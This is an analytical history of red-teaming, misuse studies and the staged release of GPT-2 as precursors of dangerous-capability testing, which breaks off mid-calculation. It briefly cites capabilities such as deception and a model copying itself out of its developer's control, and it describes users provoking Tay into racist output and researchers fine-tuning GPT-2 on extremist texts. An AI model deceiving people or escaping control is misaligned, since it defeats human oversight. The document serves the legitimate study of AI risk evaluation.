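# Misuse Studies, Red-Teaming and Capability Suites before 2022 as Precursors of Dangerous-Capability Testing

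## What a dangerous-capability evaluation is, and what existed before 2019

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a power company's network or making a biological weapon. Leading AI laboratories made these tests a standard part of their work from 2023. Before then, researchers had posed as malicious users to see what a model would give them, provoked chatbots into offensive replies, and measured general ability on large collections of tasks. Some of these methods clearly carried over into the later tests, but it is less clear that the purpose did, since very little of the early testing was meant to assess severe harm.

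### Language models and the means of testing them

Nearly all the models concerned are language models. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Developers train it by adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions fit a very large body of text. The text a user supplies is called the prompt. To write a reply, the program picks a next word at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This process, called sampling, makes testing harder because the same prompt gives different replies on different runs. If a model produces a harmful reply once in a thousand tries, a tester who draws ten samples has about a 1% chance of seeing one.

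Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It can turn a general model into a polite assistant, and more fine-tuning can undo that. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as offensive and inoffensive, so that researchers can score far more text than people could read. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested a chatbot at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They used a one-line prompt to make a language model write questions, sampled half a million of them, and judged the chatbot's answers with a smaller model they had fine-tuned as a classifier.

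### Capability, behaviour and breadth

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do when someone helps it with good prompts, extra training or tools. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its failures before others do. For chatbots, it has mostly measured how the model behaves when a user provokes it. A capability suite is a large collection of varied tasks that measures how broad a model's abilities are.

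A model's dangerous capabilities can be hard to infer from its usual behavior or its average test score. A chatbot that refuses to write malicious code may still be able to write it if a user fine-tunes away the refusals. A chatbot that insults its users is behaving badly, but the insults aren't evidence of skill at computer intrusion. A high average score over hundreds of tasks is also weak evidence of how well a model can do the one task a criminal cares about.

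Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) drew a similar distinction in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, an early argument for the new tests. They separated how capable a model is of causing extreme harm from its propensity to do so. Extreme harm meant, for example, tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or disruption on the scale of a war between states. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, weapons acquisition and a model's ability to copy itself out of its developer's control. As a rule of thumb, they treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A model's tendency to behave well therefore does not affect the result of the capability test. Shevlane and colleagues class resistance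 to malicious users as propensity, and most early red-teaming of chatbots would also fall under that heading.

### Six features of the later evaluations

Six features distinguish a full dangerous-capability evaluation from looser testing, and one can hold any earlier study against them.

1. A named actor and a path to harm. The evaluators state who would cause which harm, by what steps and with what resources. The usual term is a threat model, and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) includes it among the questions that anyone planning a red-teaming exercise should answer.
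2. A comparison with what that actor could do without the model. The difference is the model's uplift. A fluent scam email from a model proves little if the scammer could have written one, or copied one, in ten minutes.
3. Serious elicitation, which is the work of bringing out a model's best performance by prompting, fine-tuning or tools. Without it a poor score may reflect a lazy tester rather than a weak model. Shevlane and colleagues warn that users may find new ways of prompting after release.
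4. A threshold: a level of capability, which the developer fixes before testing, at which it commits to act. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* gives the scheme at the company behind ChatGPT. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs them before the company develops it further.
5. A result that bears on a release decision. At OpenAI an internal advisory group assesses risk levels and advises the leadership, and a committee of the board can delay a release until it has settled its safety concerns, according to OpenAI (2025).
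6. Testers from outside the developer. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to open their models to outside researchers, and also to independent auditors who would judge whether a model was safe to deploy. In 2023 they described the supply of such auditors as under-developed.

Some of these requirements are harder to meet than others. Naming an actor takes only a paragraph, but measuring uplift requires an experiment with a control group, or at least a fair estimate of what search engines, textbooks and hired help already provide.

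### Red teams in the military and in computer security

Red-teaming is older than AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for the Prussian forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The US military was using the term formally by the 1960s, as *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* notes.

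In September 2003, the Defense Science Board, a panel of advisers to the Pentagon, reviewed red teaming in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*. It defined red teams broadly, to include devil's advocates as well as stand-ins for the adversary. The US Army later taught the devil's-advocate role at Fort Leavenworth, where, Majumdar and colleagues write, officers learned to challenge assumptions and bring contrarian thinking into planning.

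In computer security the practice was more concrete. In June 1974 two US Air Force officers, Karger and Schell, reported in *Multics Security Evaluation* on an attempt to break into Multics, an operating system that let many people share one computer. The Air Force was considering whether one system at its Data Services Center could handle both Secret and Top Secret material. Karger and Schell carried out a penetration exercise on one Multics computer and gave preliminary results for a newer one. In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), they recalled that the assessment had found significant vulnerabilities even though Multics was more secure than other systems of its day. They thought the individual flaws mattered less than the demonstration that malicious software could subvert the protection mechanism itself. Majumdar and colleagues credit the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence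 service, with pioneering red teams for classified systems in the 1980s, but the Air Force exercise was an earlier example of red teaming, even if it was not called that.

The Multics work matches the six features well, except for uplift. The testers came from the prospective customer, the adversary was one worth worrying about, and the Air Force had a real decision to make. Uplift does not apply because in computer security the system is the target, whereas in a dangerous-capability evaluation the attacker uses the system against somebody else. Techniques for finding weak points transfer fairly easily between the two settings, but a red team that has bypassed a model's refusals still does not know how much harm the model would add.

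Writers on AI disagree about how closely AI red-teaming is, or should be, related to older forms of red-teaming. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues for treating it as a domain-specific evolution of cybersecurity red-teaming, whose tools and methods are more mature. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI companies mostly test finished models, whereas red teams once questioned a plan from its conception. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) argues that the term "remains fuzzy" in AI because the practices and organisations around it are still forming. Majumdar and colleagues also recall that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew of red-teaming unless they had worked in the military or in cybersecurity. That may be true of the field at large, but a smaller group had been recommending it for years, and Microsoft had already given everyone a reason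 to take the recommendation seriously.

### Tay, March 2016

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter, a chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. It followed XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot that some 40 million people were using in China. Tay was supposed to learn more as people talked to it, and within a day users had exploited this. Fortune (2016) reported that many of them came from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, and that Tay was soon producing racist and sexist messages of its own. Perez and colleagues report that the tweets had gone to more than 50,000 followers before Microsoft shut Tay down.

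Microsoft had tested its chatbot Tay before release. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the Microsoft executive Peter Lee described filtering, user studies with diverse groups, and stress tests under various conditions. The stated aim of the stress tests was to make talking to Tay "a positive experience", not to find out what a hostile crowd could do with it. Lee wrote that the company had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", for which he took full responsibility. Fortune pointed out that he did not explain what the oversight was, so outsiders cannot tell whether a better red team would have caught it.

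Tay showed how a chatbot could behave when users provoked it. The damage was offence and embarrassment, and nobody supposed that Tay could help with a serious crime. It mattered later because people drew two rather different lessons from it. Microsoft concluded that a developer cannot fully predict how people will misuse a system without learning from mistakes, and has to improve it step by step, often in public. Six years later, Perez and colleagues opened their paper with Lee's admission and argued that developers should discover such failures before deployment, with automated testing to supplement human effort, though they did not promise to find every critical oversight.

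### The Malicious Use report, February 2018

Two years after Tay, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) surveyed the deliberate misuse of AI. Its 26 authors aimed to cover AI and malicious intent as a whole, which they believed nobody had yet done comprehensively. They came from research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital-rights group) and several other places. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. It considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, and it sorted the threats into digital, physical and political security.

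Brundage and colleagues came close to the idea of uplift in one of their central predictions. They argued that AI could lower the cost of attacks by doing work that ordinarily needs human labour and expertise. More people could then carry out attacks, more often and against more targets. Their example was spear phishing, in which a fraudster tailors a deceptive message to one victim. Tailoring takes time, so fraudsters have had to choose between tailoring their messages and sending many of them, a trade-off that automation would ease. Brundage and colleagues had no measurements of the effect, and they acknowledged that many of the concerns about cyberattacks were hypothetical.

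They saw red-teaming partly as a way of replacing such guesses. AI developers, they argued, should use it extensively, especially in critical systems, and the workshop's participants had considered it clearly valuable. They thought it especially suited to AI-assisted hacking and to adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs that trick a model into errors. Hacking exercises could test capability by showing how much skill particular attacks required and how well they worked in practice. Most of the practical questions were left open, including who should run the exercises and what would motivate them to do so, whether a red team could catch most serious vulnerabilities or faced too wide a field, and how organisations could share what they learned without teaching attackers. They thought systematic stress-testing of AI systems in real use had only just begun.

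Their other proposal of lasting interest was pre-publication risk assessment, in which researchers would analyse what might happen if a capability became widely available, then decide whether to publish it and how much to publish. Publication can range from a vague description of an achievement, through pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-ordinary language), to source code with a trained model and tutorials. The more a laboratory shares, the less skill and computing power others need to reproduce the result. Sharing less lowers the risk of misuse but also slows research and obstructs legitimate users. Brundage and colleagues gave the example of software that imitates a chosen person's voice, which would be useful to fraudsters and propagandists but which security researchers might also want to study.

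*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked whether it might be too early to assess research for misuse risk before publication, and whether anyone could predict with high confidence which capabilities were ripe for abuse. It also warned that concern about misuse should not become an excuse for commercial secrecy, and called for those who adopted new restrictions to explain their reasons publicly. As a middle way, it described central access licensing, in which customers use a capability on a provider's remote computers, under terms and conditions, without ever receiving the underlying code.

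Of the six features, the report supplies actors and paths to harm, in scenarios, and it suggests tying decisions about publication to an assessment of risk. It contains no test of a model and no threshold. Still, it is directly connected to the evaluations of 2023. Shevlane and colleagues cite it on misuse, and five people co-wrote both papers: Shahar Avin, Jack Clark, Allan Dafoe, Sebastian Farquhar and Ben Garfinkel. This is good evidence that the same people remained worried, but weaker evidence that methods carried over, since the earlier paper had hardly any method to pass on.

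### The OpenAI Charter

Clark and two others listed OpenAI as their affiliation on the report. In its Charter, a statement of principles that Euronews (2026) dates to 2018, OpenAI similarly wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research at the time, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

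This commitment was notable because, as Brundage and colleagues had observed, researchers in the field published by default. But OpenAI did not say which capabilities would lead it to withhold work, how it would assess them, or who outside the company might check its judgement. It had to improvise answers in February 2019, when it withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because of a worry that its chief executive has since called misplaced (Altman, 2026, *Our principles*).

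## How OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, February to November 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and declined to publish it. OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, found through links that Reddit users had voted up. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that the model could continue almost any opening in a matching style and stay coherent for a page or more, though getting a good sample usually took a few tries. About half of the samples were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, but the model could do badly on technical topics, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

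OpenAI published a much smaller version of the model, with 124 million parameters, along with sampling code and a technical paper. It withheld the full model's weights (the trained parameter values needed to run it), the training data and the training code. It said it did so because people might use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It listed four malicious uses it could imagine: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing. The announcement reported no tests of these uses. The closest it came was a remark that OpenAI could fine-tune GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and have it write new ones for a chosen star rating and product category.

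OpenAI tied the decision to the warning in its Charter and called it an experiment, saying it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the results, so withholding the model would only limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the implications. The announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which press coverage attached to GPT-2.

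### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced a staged release, in which it would publish a family of models from smallest to largest and study the effects between steps. The sizes below are OpenAI's corrected parameter counts, but its early posts give 117, 345 and 762 million for the first three models.

| Month in 2019 | Largest public model | Published with it | Larger versions |
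|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters, 8% of full size | Sampling code and a technical paper | Withheld |
| May | 355 million, 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text, a first analysis of detection | Shared with selected partners |
| August | 774 million, 50% | A template legal agreement for sharing models, a report on the release | Shared with four research institutions |
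| November | 1.5 billion, full size | Code and a model for detecting GPT-2's output | None left |

In May, OpenAI released roughly 250,000 sample texts for each model and sampling setting, so researchers could study the full model's output without being able to run it.

OpenAI named seven of the factors that it had considered in May:

- how easily various users could get coherent text from each size of model
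- how much work people still had to do in producing the text
- how likely others were to replicate and publish a similar model, and how soon
- evidence of actual use, along with experts' inferences about uses that nobody could observe
- proofs of concept, such as the review generator
- the strength of demand for beneficial uses
- the views of stakeholders and experts

OpenAI did not quantify or weight these variables, or say what finding on any of them would have stopped the release. Some were measurable. The February announcement had already put the share of reasonable samples on familiar topics at about 50%, and OpenAI could have set a level at which it would hold a model back. Instead, it made an overall judgement that the 355-million-parameter model carried more risk than the smallest one but substantially less than the largest, and that many actors could already train something similar.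 It added that it remained uncertain about some of the variables.

The lack of a threshold mattered more as results came in. In August OpenAI wrote that evidence of people finding synthetic text convincing made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models", in the same post that released the 774-million-parameter model. In November it reported that readers had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million version. The small increase over the 774-million version made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. Comparing a model only with the one before is reasonable for a single step, but a series of acceptable steps can add up to a large change that nobody has approved as a whole. Had OpenAI announced beforehand that it would withhold any model scoring above 6.5, it would have had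 to withhold both of the last two models.

In August, OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this plan. By November, other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI released the full model that month, partly to help people detect GPT-2's output and partly to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

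### Partners and the search for misuse

Between releases, OpenAI relied on its own monitoring and outside researchers. It signed up four institutions to analyse both the 774-million-parameter model and the unreleased full version. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists could use GPT-2. The University of Oregon devised tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still worked after someone had fine-tuned the model. Each institution received the model under a non-commercial legal agreement, and OpenAI published a version for other organisations to reuse.

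This arrangement gave outsiders access to a model before its release, which few people in the field had tried to organise formally. OpenAI found wider coordination awkward because discussing unreleased work with other laboratories meant speaking candidly about proprietary systems, and it was often unclear whom to approach.

For its monitoring, OpenAI sorted possible malicious users into three tiers. The lowest tier was people with little skill and few resources, who might be motivated by ideology or just curiosity. The people who provoked Tay would have belonged to this tier. The middle tier had enough programming skill and money to build a malicious product, such as a spam tool. The top tier was advanced persistent threats, the security term for highly skilled, well-funded groups, often working for a state, that pursue a target over a long period.

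OpenAI then monitored the kinds of public online forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. It found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but nobody sharing malicious code and no large-scale use. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

OpenAI could learn a fair amount from this method about the lower tiers, whose members discuss their plans openly, but almost nothing about intelligence services or skilled criminals, who do not. The finding was therefore most reliable for the people least able to do serious damage. Searching for generated text would not have filled the gap, because OpenAI did not consider the detectors of the time accurate enough to work on their own. OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat and that motivated actors could build their own models anyway.

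### The replications

On 6 June 2019 Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, published his reasons for planning to release his own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. He said he would release it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. His technical post, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, describes how he taught himself machine learning in his spare time and got free computing from a Google programme for researchers. He spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros on the project.

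*The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a discussion on the internet forum LessWrong that quotes Leahy's posts at length, shows what changed his mind. Three OpenAI employees talked with him for about an hour without persuading him. He then spoke with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, and came to see the decision about releasing his model as a question of norms. Leahy now argued that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers needed to be able to delay a release without ridicule or damage to their careers. On 13 June he announced that he would keep his model private, though he still stood by most of his original arguments about GPT-2 itself.

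His copy also turned out to be poor. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that a model gives to each correct next word. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as someone guessing among 20 equally likely words. In *Addendum*, Leahy reported that GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.63 and his model 109.47 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. He doubted that his model was as dangerous as even OpenAI's smallest version, though he thought that others might have used it as a shortcut to a better one. Because the model was weak, one commenter on LessWrong called his restraint purely symbolic. That seems about right for the effect on misuse, though Leahy had deliberately based his case on the precedent. He had already published another model, slightly larger than OpenAI's medium one, that was the largest public GPT-2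 at the time.

A team at Brown University published a full-size copy of GPT-2 in late August, shortly after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that two master's students with no experience of language modelling did the work by adapting the code of another model, Grover, and rebuilding the training data from Reddit links. Google provided the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. Their model achieved perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most of the datasets they tried. They had repeatedly tried and failed to reach OpenAI's researchers with technical questions.

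They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy, and that it plainly wasn't. The argument is strong, but it applies differently to OpenAI's three tiers. A state could have paid the $50,000 on the first day, so withholding the weights never offered much protection against the top tier. Withholding them could keep the model from people without the money or skill to train one, but only while everyone who had trained one kept it private. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

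Several of these groups held back for a time. Hugging Face, a company that develops language software, decided against releasing the large GPT-2 model, and the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs published only a medium-sized version of its own text generator. But such restraint is fragile, because when any one of several groups can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everybody. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this problem the unilateralist's curse, and Leahy had won praise on LessWrong for avoiding it. OpenAI kept its full model private for more than two months after OpenGPT-2 appeared, even though OpenGPT-2 was comparable and free to download.

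### The dispute over withholding

Many people in the field, and much of the press, dismissed the February decision as a publicity stunt. More careful criticism appeared within days. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), on the website of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argued that the case for release had received too little thoughtful attention. It set out that case but took no position on whether OpenAI should have released the model.

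Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, thought OpenAI had overstated the danger. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), he pointed out that OpenAI's showcase story, about unicorns in the Andes, gave the animals one horn in one sentence and four in the next. He thought none of the samples was good enough for a malicious user to use directly. He also argued that restricting access is the only protection against destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, but that deceptive technologies lose most of their effect once the public knows about them. His example was photo editing, since people have learned to distrust photographs because they know about Photoshop.

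Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, doubted the danger for a more technical reason. He and his colleagues had built Grover, a model that writes and detects fake news articles. In *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019), he argued that propaganda has to keep closely to a specific message, and that getting existing generators to do this took a great deal of human labour.

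OpenAI answered that readers believed the text. It cited a survey by its Cornell partners in which 72% of one group judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. But a person had selected the GPT-2 articles from a larger set of samples, so the survey supports both Zellers's point about labour and OpenAI's about credibility.

The critics appear to have been right about the near-term danger. A full-size copy was public from late August, yet in November OpenAI still reported no strong evidence of misuse, so its control of the weights was not what kept misuse down in those weeks. It is hard to be as confident about states and skilled criminals, because nobody was in a position to see what they did. In 2024 Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director at the time of the release, still believed that well-founded forecasts of harm come true at some point,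 but admitted to "a poor record" on when, at what scale and how severely (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Sam Altman has more recently gone further, judging that the worry was misplaced.

A second complaint was that withholding hurt research. Zhang wrote that researchers build quickly on one another's work when they have the code and the model, and that they need both to check extraordinary claims. He also argued that OpenAI's reputation rested on its earlier openness and that other laboratories might copy its new secrecy. If a delay was necessary, he wanted a fixed release date. Zellers objected that OpenAI had shown journalists a demonstration of the full model while researchers working on defences at first got only a weaker one. The partnerships and sample outputs partly answered these complaints, but OpenAI had only four partner institutions, while Zellers's team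 shared its largest model with more than 30 research groups after checking who they were. Gokaslan and Cohen had to guess how OpenAI had cleaned its data. Withholding therefore did hurt some researchers' work, though the delay lasted only nine months, which limited the harm, and no one seems to have measured it.

The third argument was that releasing generators helps defenders. Zellers reported that Grover could distinguish its own articles from human ones with 92 to 97% accuracy, because a model that writes fake news well also learns the traces such writing leaves. He thought an online demonstration could not replace the weights, since it would either fail to stop malicious users or hamper defensive research. In *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than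 it slowed replication.

OpenAI replied that detection was harder than this suggested. A detector scanning a whole platform would need at least 99.9% accuracy, and an adversary could fine-tune a model to evade it. Grover's developers similarly warned on the project's page, *Grover* (2019), that its accuracy might fall in practice. But OpenAI moved towards its critics on whether release helps. In November it found that training a detector on a larger model's output made the detector more accurate and more robust, and it gave help with detection as a reason for publishing the full model. A developer can supply output without the weights, as OpenAI had done in May, but Zellers was right on this point insofar as defenders need the weights to study fine-tuned versions.

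He also did not favor releasing everything. He called his own vetting of applicants slow and unilateral, and wanted the field to agree on rules, perhaps with reviewers voting on whether to release a model. His group later released its largest model publicly.

### Publication norms

OpenAI argued more broadly that the field needed practice. Clark, quoted in MIT Technology Review, said that handling high-stakes research well would require historical examples, and that where none existed OpenAI had to generate its own evidence. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that a staged release achieved little for a model so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where part of the Grover team worked, applauded the intent but questioned "all the fanfare".

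The Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profits that included OpenAI, co-hosted a dinner with OpenAI on publication norms in the spring of 2019 and published a summary of the discussion. Over the summer the two began a research project, Responsible Publication Norms for Machine Learning. They wanted to work with other research organisations on questions that scientists might ask before publishing, and on possible frameworks for deciding. Peter Eckersley, the Partnership's director of research, called the staged release "a useful experiment" that had shown how many subtle details such decisions involve. At that point the project was still gathering questions, and OpenAI had no agreed standard to apply to GPT-2.

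Clark's claim about precedent has held up reasonably well. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, described the GPT-2 release as an attempt to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It recommended outside audits during staged releases and suggested that a neutral board choose who gets early access. Auditors who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they publish something unflattering. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some still recommended staged release, but also gives an example of it failing. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

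### The release against the six features

The GPT-2 release had some features of a full dangerous-capability evaluation. The clearest was its connection to a real decision, since OpenAI held back a finished model for nine months while it looked for evidence. People outside the company also tested the model, although OpenAI picked them and set the terms of their access.

OpenAI had only a partial threat model. It named types of actors and misuse, but did not connect them into a path to harm that showed where GPT-2 would help. Elicitation was somewhat more developed, because two of OpenAI's partners worked with fine-tuned versions of the model.

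OpenAI came closest to the idea of uplift in May, when it asked whether many actors could already train a model as good as the one it was about to release. This compared the model with other models, but not with the cheap labour and copied text that propagandists and spammers already had. OpenAI's comparisons between model sizes had the same limit. OpenAI set no threshold at any stage.

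## The misuse experiments on GPT-2: propaganda, fake news and detection

Before the full GPT-2 came out in November 2019, two of OpenAI's partners carried out misuse studies, experiments in which researchers pose as malicious users. A team at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda, and a team at Cornell measured how credible readers found its fake news. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's account of the release, includes both reports and OpenAI's own experiments on detecting machine-written text.

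### Extremist propaganda

Middlebury's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) worried that extremists might fine-tune a language model on their own manifestos to produce text that varied the wording but kept the ideology. Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie, who ran the study, thought extremists could use such a model to introduce recruits to an ideology, or to signal to existing members by inserting extreme text into ordinary online conversations. They thought these groups might care less about fake news than about commentary, because replies meant to flood a comment thread only need to roughly fit the original post.

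The researchers collected four sets of texts. The white-supremacist set contained manifestos by five right-wing attackers, and the jihadist set contained translated speeches by the leader of the Islamic State. The anarchist set was mostly 22 issues of a radical environmentalist magazine. Recent Marxist-Leninist writing by non-state groups was rare, so they used older works by Lenin, Mao and others, which are closer to political philosophy than to recruitment material.

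They then fine-tuned one GPT-2 model on each set. In their follow-up paper, *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) recalled that this took 10 to 12 hours on a modestly powered machine rented from Microsoft's cloud service. They had chosen the machine to match the resources of a group without state backing.

CTEC generated about 50 outputs from each model, all starting from the same neutral phrase about the greatest danger facing the world. The researchers fed the last sentence of each passage back in as the next prompt, did this three times, and joined the four passages. This let them see whether the output stayed consistent with the model's ideology over a longer text.

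The CTEC researchers had no direct way to score ideology, so they measured vocabulary. They used tf-idf, which scores how distinctive a word is of a document. The usual formula is tf × log(N/df), where tf is how often the word occurs in the document, N is the number of documents and df is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every document therefore scores zero. The ten top-scoring words for each fine-tuned model fitted its ideology, while those for ordinary GPT-2 ranged over unrelated topics. The researchers also used an algorithm that sorts texts into topics by the words they share. When they told it to find four topics, the outputs clustered clearly by ideology. A second algorithm gave less clear results, in which right-wing extremism did not stand out as a topic.

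Both kinds of measure count words and ignore their order, so shuffling the words of every output would not have changed the scores. The scores are good evidence that the models had picked up each movement's vocabulary, but no evidence that they could sustain an argument. To judge that, CTEC read the outputs itself and found them fairly consistent with their sources. There were lapses, such as an output in which the right-wing model attacked Christianity for several lines before returning to attacks on Islam, apparently because one of the manifestos had set out arguments against Christianity in order to rebut them.

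Only the researchers read the texts generated in CTEC's study. CTEC planned a survey in which extremism experts and lay people would try to tell real extremist texts from fake ones, but had not yet run it. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that CTEC had "confirmed" that fine-tuning on narrow material tends to make GPT-2's text seem more human, but CTEC's report contains no reader ratings to support this.

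CTEC also did not compare the models' output with propaganda written by people, except to check that its vocabulary matched the models' sources. An extremist group already has its manifestos and its members, who can write comments for free. Whether GPT-2 would have helped such a group depends on how much faster or better the group could have worked with it. McGuffie and Newhouse later described limitations that would have reduced the benefit. Each model covered only one ideology, and its text always kept the tone of a manifesto, which is a poor fit for the comment threads that CTEC had worried about.

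In November OpenAI summarised the result as showing that extremist groups "can use GPT-2 for misuse". The study supports only the narrower claim that a small group could afford to make a model that writes in its vocabulary. Extremists have since taken up generative AI, though mostly in other forms. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, describes Islamic State news videos and fake audio clips that appeared in several languages within days of major events. Speed and translation seem to have mattered in these cases, but CTEC had not measured either. Broekaret and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, another think tank, judge that AI makes propaganda only a moderately more severe threat, but add that small efficiency gains can compound.

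### Hand-picked fake news

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, and her co-author Miles McCain tested GPT-2's writing on human readers. They gave the model the opening of a *New York Times* article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had it write the rest. They recruited readers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each text went to 100 to 125 people, according to the methodological *Appendix* (2020) to the journal article that Kreps and McCain later published. The readers rated the text "very credible", "somewhat credible", "not very credible" or "not at all credible".

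The researchers wanted to imitate a propagandist with good English and some spare time, so they picked the outputs by hand. They kept the best two to four of every 20 or 25 and threw out those with bad grammar, factual mistakes or a wandering subject, such as a story that began with North Korea and drifted into Easter recipes.

Readers found the selected texts from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. For the 774-million- and 1.5-billion-parameter models, they did so about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the real article's score. One text from the 774-million-parameter model scored higher than the real article.

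These figures may overstate GPT-2's ability because each text opened with at least one sentence by a *Times* journalist. But the filtering was less strict than it sounds. Kreps and McCain gave two examples of the errors they screened for: a congressman who chaired a nonexistent committee, and an explanation of "DPRK", the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Both errors appear in the texts from the smallest model tested that they list as shown to readers, and most readers still found that model's texts credible. The researchers similarly wrote in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times* that readers could spot mistakes of grammar and fact and still conclude that a story was authentic.

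Other readers might have been harder to fool. Solaiman and colleagues cite an experiment by Ippolito and colleagues in which Mechanical Turk workers did about as well as chance at telling machine text from human text. University students who had first gone through several examples together did much better.

### Automated fake news

In their follow-up, Kreps and McCain used no human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three models, all from the first sentence of the same article, and a program deleted advertisements and similar stray text. This was closer to how spam or disinformation is mass-produced, with nobody checking each item. It also showed the models' overall quality, whereas hand-picking had shown only their best output.

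For each model, 200 respondents read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, using a scale from 1 to 4 for each quality. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10. The averages, which OpenAI reported in November, were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, from the smallest of the three models to the largest. Many respondents said they could not follow a logical thread through the story, and some suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written it.

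Accuracy ratings varied more between models than ratings for believability and clarity. Respondents often noticed an inaccuracy and then explained it away because the story as a whole seemed plausible. This may be why a much larger model gained so little in overall credibility, since it improved most in accuracy, which readers cared about less.

The difference of 0.65 between the 355-million and 774-million models was statistically significant, but the difference of 0.19 between the 774-million and full models was not, and chance alone could easily have produced it. Yet this small gap had inclined OpenAI towards releasing the full model.

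How much the result could have shown depends on the number of respondents and on how widely their scores varied. The published text gives no standard deviation, the usual measure of that variation, so assume it was 2 points. The standard error of the difference between two groups of 200 is then

√(2²/200 + 2²/200) = 0.2 points.

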